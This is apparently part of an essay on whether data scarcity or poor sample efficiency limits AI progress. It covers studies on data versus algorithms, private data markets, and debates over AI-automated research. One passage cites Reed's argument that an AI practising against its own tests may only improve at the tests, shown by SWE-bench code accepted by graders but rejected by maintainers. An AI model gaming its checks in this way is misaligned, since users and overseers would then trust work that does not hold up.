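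Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared how much computation each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing the recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Replacing both made it only about 15 times as efficient, so the two gains overlapped.

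These savings are in computing, and the savings in text are smaller. In compute-optimal training, the amount of text grows roughly as the square root of the computing, so six years of better recipes cut the text needed by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. This figure is rough and comes from small models, but it fits Patel's claim that the learning methods themselves have become only slightly more sample-efficient.

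The 12-fold gain from data gives less support to his argument about experts. Most of the text collections came from the same scrape of the web, and the later ones were better largely because researchers had found better ways to filter it. Greenblatt counts this as an improvement in methods, because researchers, or an AI, can find a better filter by experiment without paying anyone to write new text. Patel and Han also point out that clean data matters more for small models, and that many changes to the recipes were meant to make very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment couldn't show.

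Other research also suggests that new algorithms have contributed less to AI progress than people thought. An earlier estimate was that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress, and a few changes that work best at large scale may explain much of the rest.

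Patel and Greenblatt disagree more about where better data comes from than about whether data matters. If it comes mostly from experts, progress will be slow wherever experts are scarce. But if it comes from filtering, automatic checks and AI labour, companies can produce much more of it, at least for tasks that a computer can check.

### Where data is still scarce

The table gives judgements for several kinds of task, based on the evidence so far. "Sensory data" here means data that today's multimodal models lack.

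| Kind of task | Does missing sensory data hold AI back? | Does low sample efficiency? | What else does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming with automatic checks | No | Very little | Finding useful problems to practise on |
| Common office tasks | Seldom | It raises the cost | Judging whether the work is good |
| Rare or private skills | Seldom | Yes | Access to records |
| Projects that take years | Seldom | Yes | Waiting for results |
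| Learning one job over months | Seldom | Yes | Keeping what was learned |
| Handling objects | Yes | Yes | Speed and hardware |

AI tests have gaps even for common office work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public AI tests to the tasks that make up American jobs. The tests covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. They reached 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. This suggests that outsiders have little idea how well AI does most jobs. It doesn't mean AI can't do the other 95% of tasks, because companies also have private tests and training data.

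Some office jobs may need better visual data. Patel likes to ask when AI will replace his video editors, and Greenblatt says this depends heavily on how much effort companies put into making models understand video. An editor has to notice timing and facial expressions, which a transcript mostly leaves out. We can't tell from this example whether models need more video or need to learn more from the video they have.

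Examples of private skills exist, but their owners won't share them. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that companies often insist that AI suppliers never train on their data. A firm that shared what makes it special could help its competitors.

Forethought gives an example in which firms fail to sell their data even though they would all gain. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make a profit of $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profit rises to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the total is $5, but the third firm then holds the only missing data and takes $4. Each firm does better by being the last to sell, so the deal may fail.

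One way round this is to train a private copy of the model that works only for the firm that supplied the data. Forethought expects such deals but concedes that learning would be slower, because the model couldn't combine several firms' records. A private copy would also do fewer jobs, so the cost of training it would be spread over fewer uses. These limits would make a more sample-efficient model much more valuable.

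Slow feedback causes trouble even inside AI companies. When Patel asked which part of AI research is hardest to check automatically, Greenblatt chose decisions about very large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. Companies can partly avoid the problem by training smaller models, which let them run more experiments, but someone who runs a hospital or builds power stations can't do this. People also get few tries at such work and often do it badly, so matching human sample efficiency would help an AI do it but wouldn't make the AI reliable.

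Greenblatt estimates that after an hour with a large body of unfamiliar code, a leading model can understand it about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks. The model then stops improving and can't match someone who has worked on the code for two years. In-context learning therefore seems to replace the first weeks of experience on the job but not the later years. This may be why Patel expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, even though programming is one of the things AI does best. He says engineers deal every day with problems unlike anything in the training data.

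Both explanations apply most clearly to handling objects. Text and ordinary video don't record how hard a hand grips, so some of the necessary data is missing. Robots also learn much less from millions of hours of demonstrations than a person learns in a few hours at the controls.

### Could AI research remove the limit?

AI companies hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Forethought argues that this could work. With today's methods, an AI might need millions of examples of every job. But if AI became much better than people at AI research, it could discover a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Collecting those examples would be fairly quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience of each job to learn from.

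Forethought argues that a learning method developed inside a data centre could still work outside it, because learning methods carry over to new subjects much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's method learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go. Similarly, people can learn algebra even though evolution shaped human learning long before algebra existed. An AI company could also test a new method on tasks unlike the ones it was developed for, such as using unfamiliar accounting software, before trying it on real jobs.

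Forethought admits that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also expects a "paradigm tax" to slow progress afterwards. Today's models understand the transformer, the network design behind most language models, because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and a model that learns inefficiently couldn't learn much from one paper. Forethought thinks this would slow each step of progress by about the same proportion. If the first step would have taken four months and the next one month, they might take six months and a month and a half instead, so progress would still speed up. That assumes the steps would have become shorter without the tax, which is the main point in dispute.

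Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that efficient learning wouldn't be enough, because most skills need practice and for most of them there is nothing to practise on. Making an AI a thousand times as sample-efficient doesn't help if it has no relevant examples. The internet is full of advice about negotiating but has few step-by-step records of negotiations. Reed compares training on such text to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. He notes that Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave online is the work itself.

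Reed thinks simulated practice wouldn't solve this either. Nobody knows customers' preferences about a new product until it is on sale, and an AI that practised against its own tests might only get better at the tests. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. As an example, Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders had accepted on SWE-bench, a programming test.

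This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could master every job before leaving the data centre, but a weaker one against the idea that an AI could learn quickly once it starts work. A new employee also begins with no experience of the company, and sample efficiency determines how much they need. Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against this view, since models learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical person. However, those games have clear goals and take people only about ten minutes.

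Greenblatt adds that AI wouldn't need every human skill to transform the economy. It could do so by being extremely good at designing chips, factories and robots, even if it were poor at politics. Results in those fields are easier to measure than in politics, though finding out whether a factory works still requires building it.

Reed and Forethought both think that AI will need data from real work, and disagree mainly about how much. The amount needed probably differs between jobs. Four months of recordings would show a thousand accountants closing their monthly books several times each, which may be plenty for an efficient learner. But the recordings wouldn't show a five-year construction project from beginning to end, or what would have happened if people had chosen differently.
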